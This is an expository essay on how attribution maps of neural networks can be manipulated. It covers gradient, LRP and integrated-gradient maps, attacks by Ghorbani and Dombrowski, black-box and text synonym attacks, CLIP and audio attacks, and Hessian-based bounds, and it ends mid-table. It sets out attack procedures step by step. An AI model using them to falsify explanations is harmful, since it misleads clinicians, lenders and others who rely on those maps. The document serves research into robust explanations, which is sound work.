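# How easily attribution explanations of neural networks can be manipulated, and which training choices limit it

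## Attribution maps and what it means to manipulate one

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to a neural network's prediction. It is also called an explanation map or saliency map. For a photograph, the features are the pixels, and software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the picture. Such maps are useful to doctors, lenders and scientists because a neural network can contain millions of weights, and nobody can tell why it made a decision by reading them directly.

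Attribution maps are easy to manipulate. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) calls an image's map fragile if someone can construct a second image that looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label, but has a substantially different map. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) proposes three ways to train networks whose maps are harder to manipulate: shrinking the weights (weight decay), replacing kinked activation functions with smooth ones, and penalising curvature in the network's output. To judge these methods, we need to define what a map is and what counts as manipulating one.

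### From a class score to a map

A classifier takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as the colour intensities of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software conventionally computes attribution maps from the score before the softmax (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*). Below, $g(x)$ is the pre-softmax score of the predicted class.

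Layers of neurons lie between the input and the score. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A popular choice is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero.

The simplest map is the gradient map, $h(x) = \nabla g(x)$. Its $i$-th entry, the derivative $\partial g/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ increases slightly and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied this map to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It takes little compute because backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the input, yields all the derivatives in a single pass.

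A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which is not quite the same as how much the feature contributes to it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the difference with the one-feature function $1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, and the feature accounts for all of that increase. At $x = 1$, however, the curve is nearly flat, with a derivative of about 0.034, so the gradient map would give the feature a score close to zero.

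Two other methods try to get closer to contribution. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

$$h_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For a linear model this is the exact contribution of each feature. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, for instance a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

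$$h_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt.$$

The scores in this map add up to exactly $g(x) - g(\bar{x})$, a property with the name completeness.

A small example shows how the three methods differ. Let the score be $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, a function also used by Sarpong and Commey, and let the input be (2, 3), where the score is 6. The gradient map is (3, 2). Gradient times input gives (6, 6), which adds up to twice the score because the model is not linear. Integrated gradients gives (3, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 6) with the baseline (2, 0), because only the second feature then differs from the baseline. Both of these maps are correct, but they measure the change in score from different baselines. Maps can therefore disagree even when nobody has manipulated them.

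*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which adds one rule to ordinary backpropagation at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the neuron was inactive in the forward pass, and guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), this makes the map somewhat sharper, with fewer high-scoring pixels.

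Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the prediction as a quantity to share out. In the version that Dombrowski and colleagues use, the output neuron of the predicted class starts with a relevance of 1 and all other output neurons with 0. Each neuron $j$ then hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

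$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_m a_m w_{mj}^{+}} \, R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ if that weight is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives an activation of 2 through a weight of 1, and an activation of 1 through a weight of 3. The two input neurons contribute 2 and 3, so they get relevances of 0.4 and 0.6. A third input neuron with a negative weight would get none. The last step, down to the pixels, uses a slightly different rule that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

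*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) sets out LRP's conservation principle, which is that the relevances in every layer add up to the same total. That total is the class score in the paper's version and 1 in the version above.

Gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients are computed from true derivatives of $g$, so theorems about those derivatives apply to them fairly directly. Guided backpropagation and LRP use their own rules to propagate values back through the network, so a theorem about gradients does not automatically cover them, even if experiments suggest similar behaviour.

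### What counts as a manipulation

An input manipulation adds a small change $\delta$ to the input and leaves the network alone. It succeeds if three conditions hold together:

1. The output barely changes: $g(x + \delta) \approx g(x)$.
2. The map changes clearly: $h(x + \delta)$ is far from $h(x)$.
3. The change to the input is too small for a person to notice: $\|\delta\|$ is small.

A change in the attribution map is surprising only if the prediction stays the same and the input looks unchanged. The map ought to change when the prediction does, and a visibly different input would have a different explanation anyway.

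Researchers differ in how strictly they apply the first condition. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the predicted label stay the same, so the network's confidence can change. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, require the probability of every class to stay approximately the same. This is harder to achieve but also more troubling, because a user who watches the confidence values would see nothing unusual. For the third condition, Ghorbani and colleagues limit the change to any single pixel, while Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues limit the overall length of $\delta$. Both limits are proxies for whether a person would notice the change.

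Manipulations also differ in the attacker's goal. An untargeted manipulation only has to spoil the map, for example by lowering the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. A targeted one has to produce a particular result. Ghorbani and colleagues include a modest version, in which the attacker tries to concentrate the scores in a chosen region of the image. In the more ambitious version that Dombrowski and colleagues studied in 2019, the attacker picks an entire map $h^t$ in advance, even that of an unrelated picture, and tries to alter the input so that its map matches $h^t$.

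An attribution map can also change without an attacker. Cameras and scanners add noise, and a common test imitates this by adding a random number to every input value. The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues defines the noise level $\nu$ as the standard deviation of the added numbers divided by the range of possible input values. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a noise level of 0.025 means a typical change of about 6 units per pixel. The paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", although the noise is random and not chosen to be harmful.

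A deliberate attack uses the network's derivatives to search for the direction that most changes the attribution map, or moves it towards a target, without changing the prediction. Random noise is spread across all of an image's thousands of input values, so it is unlikely to move in such a direction. A map that changes under random noise is therefore unreliable, but passing this test doesn't rule out vulnerability to an attack. Only a worst-case test, which searches for the most damaging small change, can assess that vulnerability.

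In model manipulation, whoever trains the network alters its weights, not the input, so that the maps mislead while the predictions on real data remain the same. This requires control of the model, whereas input manipulation requires control of the input and usually some knowledge of the network. The three training choices of Dombrowski and colleagues address only input manipulation.

### Who is harmed

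Ghorbani and colleagues describe a pathologist who relies on a network to classify tissue images. The network labels an image as malignant, and the map highlights one section of it. The pathologist may examine that section more closely, look for similar features in other patients, or take the next bi​opsy there. If a second image, indistinguishable from the first and also labelled malignant, has a map that highlights a different section, the map is useless for deciding where to look, even though the diagnosis is correct. An attacker who manipulated the map could choose where the biopsy is taken. This attack is hypothetical, but researchers do use maps in this field. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) computed LRP heatmaps for networks that classify microscope images of tissue,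 with red for pixels that favour a class and blue for pixels that contradict it.

In credit scoring, an attribution map may serve as evidence. A bank that refuses a loan might use one to show that the applicant's gender played no part. Dombrowski and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that an applicant could alter the input so that the decision appears to rest on a forbidden feature, and then contest it. The bank, as the model's owner, could manipulate the map to hide real discrimination. The applicant's version is less convincing in practice, because the idea of an imperceptible change comes from images and fits them best. A loan application has a few dozen entries at most, and even a small change to someone's stated income is a false statement, unlike a two-unit change to a pixel.

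Unstable attribution maps can also do harm when nobody is being dishonest. If ordinary noise would have produced a different map, a scientist learns little from the map about which features of a measurement matter.

### Measuring how far a map has moved

Checking the second condition requires a numerical comparison of two maps. Researchers usually first add up the absolute scores of the three colour channels at each pixel and rescale each map so that its scores sum to 1. They then mostly use three measures to compare the maps.

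Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding scores. It is 0 for identical maps and grows as they diverge. The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) compares patterns instead of absolute values. For maps $a$ and $b$ with averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$,

$$\mathrm{PCC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}.$$

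For example, the four-pixel maps $a = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $b = (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2)$ both average 0.25. Their deviations from that average are (0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15) for $a$ and (0.05, 0.15, −0.15, −0.05) for $b$. Each of the four products is 0.0075, so the numerator of the PCC is 0.03. The squared deviations sum to 0.05 in both maps, so the denominator is 0.05. The PCC is therefore 0.6, and the MSE is 0.01.

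A PCC of 1 means the same pattern up to scale and offset, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means an exact reversal. (The 2019 paper gives the range as 0 to 1, which leaves out reversed patterns.) Doubling every score in $a$ keeps the PCC between the old and new versions at 1 but gives an MSE of 0.075, much higher than for the rearranged map $b$. This is one reason to rescale the maps before comparing them.

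The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares the average brightness, contrast and local pattern of two maps window by window, then averages the results. Identical maps score 1. Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way can change SSIM but not PCC, because SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours.

Ghorbani and colleagues use two measures based on ranking. Spearman's rank correlation is the PCC of the pixels' ranks, and top-$k$ intersection counts how many of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels the two maps share. Results on different measures are not interchangeable. In the example above, the top two pixels are the same pair in $a$ and $b$, so a user who looks only at the highlights would see no change, even though the PCC is 0.6.

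### Kinks, softplus and the Hessian

ReLU's kink at zero explains much of why gradient maps are easy to manipulate. Suppose a single neuron computes ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (1.01, 1), its output is 0.01 and its gradient is (1, −1). Moving the input to (0.99, 1) lowers the output by only 0.01, to 0, but changes the gradient to (0, 0). A whole ReLU network is likewise piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries between them.

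Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right).$$

The number $\beta$ controls the rounding. A small $\beta$ gives a gentle bend, and as $\beta$ grows, the curve approaches ReLU. With $\beta = 10$ in the neuron above, the same step from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) changes the gradient only slightly, from about (0.52, −0.52) to (0.48, −0.48), whereas with ReLU it changed abruptly.

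The Hessian puts a figure on such changes. It is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 g / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, and each entry is the rate at which the gradient score of one feature changes as another feature moves. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla g(x + \delta) \approx \nabla g(x) + H\delta.$$

In the product example, $g = x_1 x_2$, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 changes the gradient map from (3, 2) to (3, 2.1). The Frobenius norm summarizes the whole matrix in one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here it is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

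A ReLU network's Hessian is zero inside each linear region and undefined at the boundaries between regions, so it does not capture the attribution map's jumps at those boundaries. Softplus turns each jump into a steep but finite slope that appears in the Hessian.

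## How an attack changes the map and keeps the prediction

An attacker has to find a change to the input that alters the attribution map a lot and the output hardly at all. Images offer many ways to do this. A picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to test classifiers, typically enters a network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust about 150,000 numbers. For small changes, holding all 1,000 class scores constant imposes only 1,000 conditions on those numbers. Attacks differ in how they search among the changes that meet these conditions and in what the attacker has to know about the network.

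### Spoiling a map

Ghorbani and colleagues published the first such attacks in 2017. They looked for the change $\delta$ that makes the map of $x + \delta$ as different as possible from the map of $x$, provided that no pixel value moves by more than a limit $\epsilon$ and the predicted label stays the same. They tried three definitions of "different":

- The top-$k$ attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest.
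- The mass-centre attack shifts the map's centre of mass, which is the average position of the pixels weighted by their scores, as far as it can.
- The region attack raises the combined score of an area that the attacker has picked.

The search works the same way for each measure. In each round, the attacker computes how the measure responds to each pixel value, moves every value by 0.5 in the direction that increases the difference, and brings any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit. After 300 rounds, the attacker discards the intermediate images whose predicted label has changed and, from the rest, keeps the one whose map has changed most. The search doesn't take the prediction into account, so only this final selection ensures that the label stays the same.

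Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attacks on 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They also trained their own network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that distributes relevance according to how much each neuron's activation differs from its value on a reference input. For comparison, they randomly added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at every pixel.

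Even the random changes had a large effect. At $\epsilon = 8$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, whichever method produced the map. For comparison, two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 by chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also observed that random changes left the overall shape of the map largely intact, which is possible because the highest scores can move to different pixels on the same object.

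The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks were far more effective than random changes under the same limit, and the mass-centre attack changed the map most visibly. In one example of the region attack, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map's focus had moved to a cloud above it. No attack changed a predicted label, and the network's confidence stayed about the same. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, and CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than ImageNet images.

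Ghorbani and colleagues explain the last result by the number of input values, using a model with a single neuron. Let the score be $S(x) = \varphi(w \cdot x)$, where $\varphi$ is a smooth function and $w$ is a list of $d$ weights. The gradient map is $\varphi'(w \cdot x)\, w$, and a small step $\delta$ changes it by approximately

$$H\delta = \varphi''(w \cdot x)\,(w \cdot \delta)\, w.$$

How far the map moves therefore depends on $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and its entries all have the same magnitude, so each is $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. If the attacker changes every input value by $\epsilon$ with random signs, the terms of $w \cdot \delta$ mostly cancel and the sum is typically about $\epsilon$. If the signs match those of $w$, every term is positive and the sum is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. Matching the signs therefore makes the sum about 388 times as large as random signs typically do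 for an ImageNet image, and about 55 times as large for a CIFAR-10 image.

The single neuron is too simple in two other respects. Matching the signs of $w$ is the quickest way to change the score, so this attack would disturb the prediction as well. The new map is also still a multiple of $w$, so its pattern is unchanged, and rescaling both maps to the same total removes the difference between them. A real network combines many neurons with different weights, so its map can change in pattern as well as size. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the direction that changes the map fastest is roughly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction fastest. An attacker can therefore change the map without changing the prediction much.

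### Reproducing a map of the attacker's choice

Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues made the map match a picture that the attacker had chosen in advance. Their attack starts with an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, and adjusts the image to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2.$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image, and $g$ is the outputs of all classes, not just the predicted one. The first term is large when the map is far from the target, and the second is large when the outputs have changed. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of a change in the outputs relative to a mismatch in the map. Unlike the 2017 attacks, this one includes the prediction in the search objective.

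The attacker minimises the loss by gradient descent, repeatedly changing each pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After each step, the attacker brings any value outside the valid range back into it. The loss has no term for the size of the change to the image. The search starts from the original image and takes small steps, and Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how much the image had changed.

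For a ReLU network, this procedure stalls on the first term. To lower the mismatch in a gradient map, gradient descent needs to know how the map responds to each pixel, and that is the Hessian:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{\text{adv}}} \|\nabla g(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 = 2H\,\big(\nabla g(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\big).$$

In this formula, $g$ is again the score of the predicted class. Since $H$ is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so is the whole expression. The earlier example neuron, ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$, has the gradient map (1, −1) at the input (1.01, 1). If the target map is (0, 0), the squared mismatch is 2. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.99 would reach the target, but lowering it to 1.005 leaves the mismatch at 2. The loss is flat around the starting point, so its derivative there is zero even though the target is nearby.

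Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing every ReLU with a softplus during the search. With $\beta = 10$, the same neuron has the gradient map (0.52, −0.52) and a squared mismatch of about 0.55, whose slope with respect to $x_1$ is about 5.2. Gradient descent now lowers $x_1$, which is also the right direction for the ReLU neuron. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used the same substitution.

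A small $\beta$ gives a smoother loss, but the softplus network then resembles the original less closely. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore usually raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, which improved the results slightly but was not essential. For DenseNet-121, they had to raise it from 30 to 300 because the maps at lower values did not look like those of the ReLU network. For LRP, raising $\beta$ did not speed up the search, because LRP's rules do not use the second derivative of the activation function. They used the softplus network only to find the altered image, then put that image through the original ReLU network, so the results describe the unmodified network.

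The main experiment used VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and six attribution methods: gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Pattern attribution is ordinary backpropagation with each weight multiplied by a pattern learned from data. For each method, Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images. Each run altered one image to make its map resemble the map of another. In one run, a picture of a dog ended up with the map of a cat picture.

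The predicted class did not change for any image, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was on the order of 0.001 for all six methods. The manipulated maps were close to their targets, and the altered images were close to the originals, as measured by MSE, PCC and SSIM. Gradient maps of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is limited to two example images, with LRP maps of a VGG-16 network.

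An explanation based on gradients alone would not have predicted that the attack also works on guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness of gradient maps to the strong curvature of the network's level sets, the sets of inputs with the same output. They report that smoothing a map after training makes all six methods harder to manipulate.

### Attacks that need only predictions and maps

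Both of these attacks require the network's weights, or at least derivatives computed from them, and hundreds or thousands of steps per image. An outsider who submits images to someone else's system usually has neither the weights nor the derivatives. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe an attack for this situation. The attacker sees only the system's predictions and attribution maps, and alters the image in a single step:

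1. Classify the original image and note the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
2. From a collection of images of the runner-up class, take the one that the network classifies with the most confidence.
3. Obtain the map of that image and select a fraction $k$ of its colour values, starting with the highest positive scores.
4. At those positions, blend the second image into the original with a small weight $\alpha$, so that each new value is $(1 - \alpha)$ times the old one plus $\alpha$ times the value from the second image.

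Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet with the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16, which processes an image as a sequence of square patches. They measured the change in a map by adding up the absolute differences of all scores and dividing by the total of the original scores, so 0% means the maps are identical. They used Gaussian noise at matching settings as the baseline.

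The attack worked well on the transformer. With a weight of 3% and a fifth of the positive features, it changed the maps of DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs, by 88.6% on average, compared with 41.1% for noise. Confidence in the predicted class moved by 1.4 percentage points. On ResNet-18, the same settings gave 49.0% for the attack and 41.9% for noise. With only 1% of the features, noise changed the maps more than the attack did, by 15.1% against 11.5%. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the baseline at equal $\alpha$, but their ResNet-18 results only partly support this.

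Stronger settings change the map more but are easier to notice. At a weight of 15% and 80% of the features, the transformer's maps changed by 189% and its confidence changed by 13 points. Pesce and colleagues chose weights ranging from invisible to quite visible, judging visibility by SSIM rather than by asking people. The noisy images scored slightly higher on SSIM than the attacked ones, so the comparison with noise at equal $\alpha$ somewhat favours the attack.

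Multiplying every score by the same factor counts as a change, as it does with MSE, so the percentages cannot show how much of a difference a user would see in a heatmap. The method also doesn't let the attacker choose the new map. It disrupts the old one with features of another class, and in this respect it is closer to the attacks of 2017 than to those of 2019.

A similar attack works on text, although an attacker can't change a word imperceptibly. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces TextExplanationFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The attacker needs to see only the class scores and the attribution map, which has one score per word. The attack first blanks out each word in turn to find the ones whose absence changes the map most. Starting with those, it tries synonyms of the same part of speech, rejects any that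 change the predicted class, and keeps the one that moves the map furthest from the original. It stops after replacing a set share of the words.

Ivankay and colleagues tested this on five datasets and six network architectures, including the transformers BERT and RoBERTa, and found lower correlations between the original and new maps in every case. In one news item, the changes included replacing "Romania" with "Rumania" and "location" with "places". The two integrated-gradients maps were almost uncorrelated, with a Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) of −0.07, while the predicted probability of the correct class, world news, went from 0.99 to 0.97. A few synonym swaps in a film review lowered the PCC to 0.18.

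It is debatable whether these changes are small. The attack also replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", a different politician, in the news item, and "power" with "wattage" in the film review. A reader comparing the two versions would spot the changes at once, and the new version might seem odd even on its own. Some change in the map is also legitimate when the words have changed. The attack is most convincing where the replacement is equivalent, as with the two spellings of Romania.

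### Other models and other kinds of map

Two studies from 2026 again assume an attacker who can compute derivatives, but cover models other than ordinary image classifiers. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space and labels an image with the phrase whose vector is closest. A common way to make a map for CLIP is to compare each patch of the image with a phrase such as "bench" and highlight the patches that match it best. Their attack, X-Shift, alters the image so that chosen patches match a different phrase, such as "ground", while the image as a whole still matches "bench".

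Babadi and Karimipour call this a grey-box attack and write at one point that it needs no access to the model's parameters. But the algorithm uses the derivative of its loss with respect to every pixel, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the model. CLIP's weights are public, so a copy is easy to get. Some of the effect also carries over to other versions of CLIP whose derivatives the attacker never used.

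The effect is moderate. Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the top-scoring patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. On ImageNet, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55, so roughly 62 to 71% of the top patches stayed in the top set. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, it was between 0.73 and 0.87, so at least about 84% stayed. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that attackers can manipulate CLIP's maps "arbitrarily".

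The largest average change in any class probability was 0.004, but a change that small doesn't guarantee that the predicted label stayed the same. In an appendix, ordinary attacks that did change the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. CLIP's probabilities in this setup are evidently so close together that a tiny shift can change the label. Better evidence is that X-Shift preserved the label in both of that appendix's examples, with no pixel value changing by more than 4 on the scale from 0 to 255.

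Babadi and Karimipour's ablation, which switched off parts of the loss, raises a further doubt. Removing the term that is supposed to move the map lowered the overlap from 0.79 to 0.72. This means the top patches changed more than under the complete attack, although the paper describes the version without the term as barely moving the map.

Changes that a person would notice can be predicted more precisely in sound than in images. Loud sounds mask quieter ones at nearby frequencies, and engineers can estimate the masking threshold, which is how loud an added noise may be at each frequency before a listener hears it. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, built this threshold into an attack on networks that detect AI-generated songs. Their loss rewards a map that differs from the original, and penalises both added noise above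 the threshold and a change in the prediction. They attacked LRP and Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients in a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions.

In tests on 100 recordings and three networks, the altered songs scored between 3.8 and 4.4 on a standard computed measure of audio quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. Songs altered by an attack that limited only the size of the noise, and ignored how audible it was, scored about 2.8. Dense rock and electronic tracks were easier to attack than quiet classical recordings, probably because they can hide more noise. How small a change must be to go unnoticed therefore depends on the input, so a single numerical limit for all inputs only crudely approximates what people perceive.

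Kitłowski and colleagues report average heatmaps and rank the networks by vulnerability, but they do not report how similar the maps were before and after the attack. Their study is good evidence that the attack can be nearly inaudible, but weaker evidence of how much it changes the maps.

### What "arbitrary" means

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can manipulate attribution maps arbitrarily, but this applies only to the pattern of scores across pixels. They compared the absolute values of scores on rescaled maps, so the attack only has to put the right share of the total score on each pixel, without reproducing the size or sign of the original derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues also rescaled their maps, so that their attacks would change the relative importance of the pixels and not just the overall level of the scores.

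Sarpong and Commey go further in their summary of these two papers and write that the change in the map "can be made arbitrarily large". They offer no proof, and the claim is false for the gradient map of a given ReLU network. Such a network has finitely many neurons, each either active or inactive, so it has finitely many linear regions and finitely many different gradients. If the longest gradient has length $M$, no change to the input can move the gradient map by more than $2M$.

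The change in the map relative to the change in the input has no upper limit. For ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$, an arbitrarily short step across the kink changes the map by about 1.41, but no longer step changes it by more.

The claim that an attack can produce an arbitrary pattern rests on experiments. The targets were mostly maps of other photographs. One exception was an image of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated", which the attack reproduced as the map of an unrelated picture. A ReLU network has only finitely many gradients, so its gradient map cannot match every possible target exactly, and nobody has shown that an invisible change to the input can bring it close to all of them. These limits are little comfort to someone reading a heatmap, because software usually rescales the scores to a fixed range of colours, so the reader sees only the pattern.

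## Why curvature limits how far a map can move

The gradient map can only move far if the gradient changes quickly somewhere between the original input and the altered one. The Hessian measures how quickly the gradient changes, so limiting the Hessian also limits how far an attacker can move the map. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2019 for attacks that leave the output exactly unchanged, and replaced it in 2020 with a simpler and more general one.

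A network with two inputs is enough to see both bounds at work. The 2020 paper uses this one in an appendix:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{act}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) + \mathrm{act}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

It has two neurons with the same activation function, act. The sum $u$ enters the first neuron, and the sum $v$ enters the second. The neurons' weight vectors, $w_u = (0.707, 0.707)$ and $w_v = (0.707, -0.707)$, both have length 1 and are at right angles.

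The inputs $P = (0.05, -0.0914)$ and $Q = (0.05, 0.0914)$ lie 0.183 apart. At $P$, $u$ is −0.029 and $v$ is 0.1. At $Q$ the two values are swapped, so both inputs give the same output whatever the activation function.

With ReLU, only the neuron with the positive sum contributes. The output is 0.1 at both inputs, but the gradient is $w_v$ at $P$ and $w_u$ at $Q$. The two gradients are 90 degrees apart, and their difference, (0, 1.41), has length 1.41. An attacker who moved the input from $P$ to $Q$ would reverse the sign of the second feature's score without changing the output.

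### The bound along a path

If a car accelerates by at most 3 metres per second each second, its speed can rise by at most 6 metres per second in two seconds. The bound on the gradient map uses the same reasoning, with the gradient in place of speed and the Hessian in place of acceleration.

Consider the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The change in the gradient between its ends is the sum of all the small changes along the way:

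$$\nabla g(x + \delta) - \nabla g(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\, \delta \; dt.$$

This equation is exact, unlike the small-step approximation $H\delta$, which uses the Hessian at the starting point only. Three steps turn it into a bound:

1. The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, so the change in the map is at most $\int_0^1 \|H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\|\, dt$.
2. Multiplying a vector by a matrix lengthens it by at most the matrix's Frobenius norm, so $\|H\delta\| \le \|H\|_F\, \|\delta\|$.
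3. If the Frobenius norm is nowhere larger than some number $H^*$, we can put $H^*$ in its place.

The result is

$$\|\nabla g(x + \delta) - \nabla g(x)\| \le H^* \, \|\delta\|.$$

Dombrowski and colleagues state it for any curve $\gamma$ between the two inputs, with the curve's length $L(\gamma)$ instead of $\|\delta\|$. The curve could be the sequence of images that an attack passes through during its search. The change in the map depends only on the two ends, however, so the straight line usually gives the best bound. (The paper's formula for $L(\gamma)$ integrates the length of the position vector, which is a misprint for the length of the velocity.)

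The paper assumes that the bound $H^*$ holds for every possible input, but the proof uses only the Hessian along the path. A bound on the Hessian within a given distance of the input therefore covers all changes up to that length.

The proof also requires $g$ to be twice differentiable. Replacing ReLU with softplus removes the kinks in the activation functions, but the network that Dombrowski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 also has two max-pooling layers, each of which keeps only the largest of four neighbouring values. The gradient jumps whenever a different value becomes the largest, so strictly speaking the bound doesn't apply to this network even with softplus.

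Limiting the slope of $g$ is not a substitute for limiting its curvature. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) define a map as robust if its change is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. One of their theorems derives this property from a limit on how fast the output changes, but as worded it cannot hold for ReLU networks in general. For example, the slope of ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$ never exceeds 1.41, but its gradient map jumps at the kink, where $x_1 = x_2$. Another of their theorems, which uses the Hessian, agrees with the bound above for small steps.

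### Where the bound is informative

For softplus, the slope at an incoming sum $z$ is $s(\beta z)$, where $s(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ runs from 0 to 1. The gradient of the example network is therefore

$$\nabla g = s(\beta u)\, w_u + s(\beta v)\, w_v.$$

Going from $P$ to $Q$ swaps $u$ and $v$, so the gradient changes by $\big(s(0.1\beta) - s(-0.029\beta)\big)(w_u - w_v)$. The vector $w_u - w_v$ has length 1.41. At $\beta = 10$ the two slopes are 0.731 and 0.427, so the change has length $0.304 \times 1.41 = 0.43$.

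We need the largest Hessian norm to compute the bound. The second derivative of softplus is $\beta s (1 - s)$, which peaks at $\beta/4$ when its input is zero. Since the two weight vectors are at right angles and have length 1, the Hessian's two eigenvalues are the second derivatives of the two neurons. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\beta/4 \approx 0.354\beta$. Multiplying by the distance of 0.183 gives a bound of about $0.065\beta$.

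The table compares this bound with the actual change. Its last column replaces the Frobenius norm with the size of the largest eigenvalue.

| Activation | Gradient map at P | Gradient map at Q | Actual change | Bound, Frobenius norm | Bound, largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.707, −0.707) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.41 | none | none |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.743, −0.671) | (0.743, 0.671) | 1.34 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
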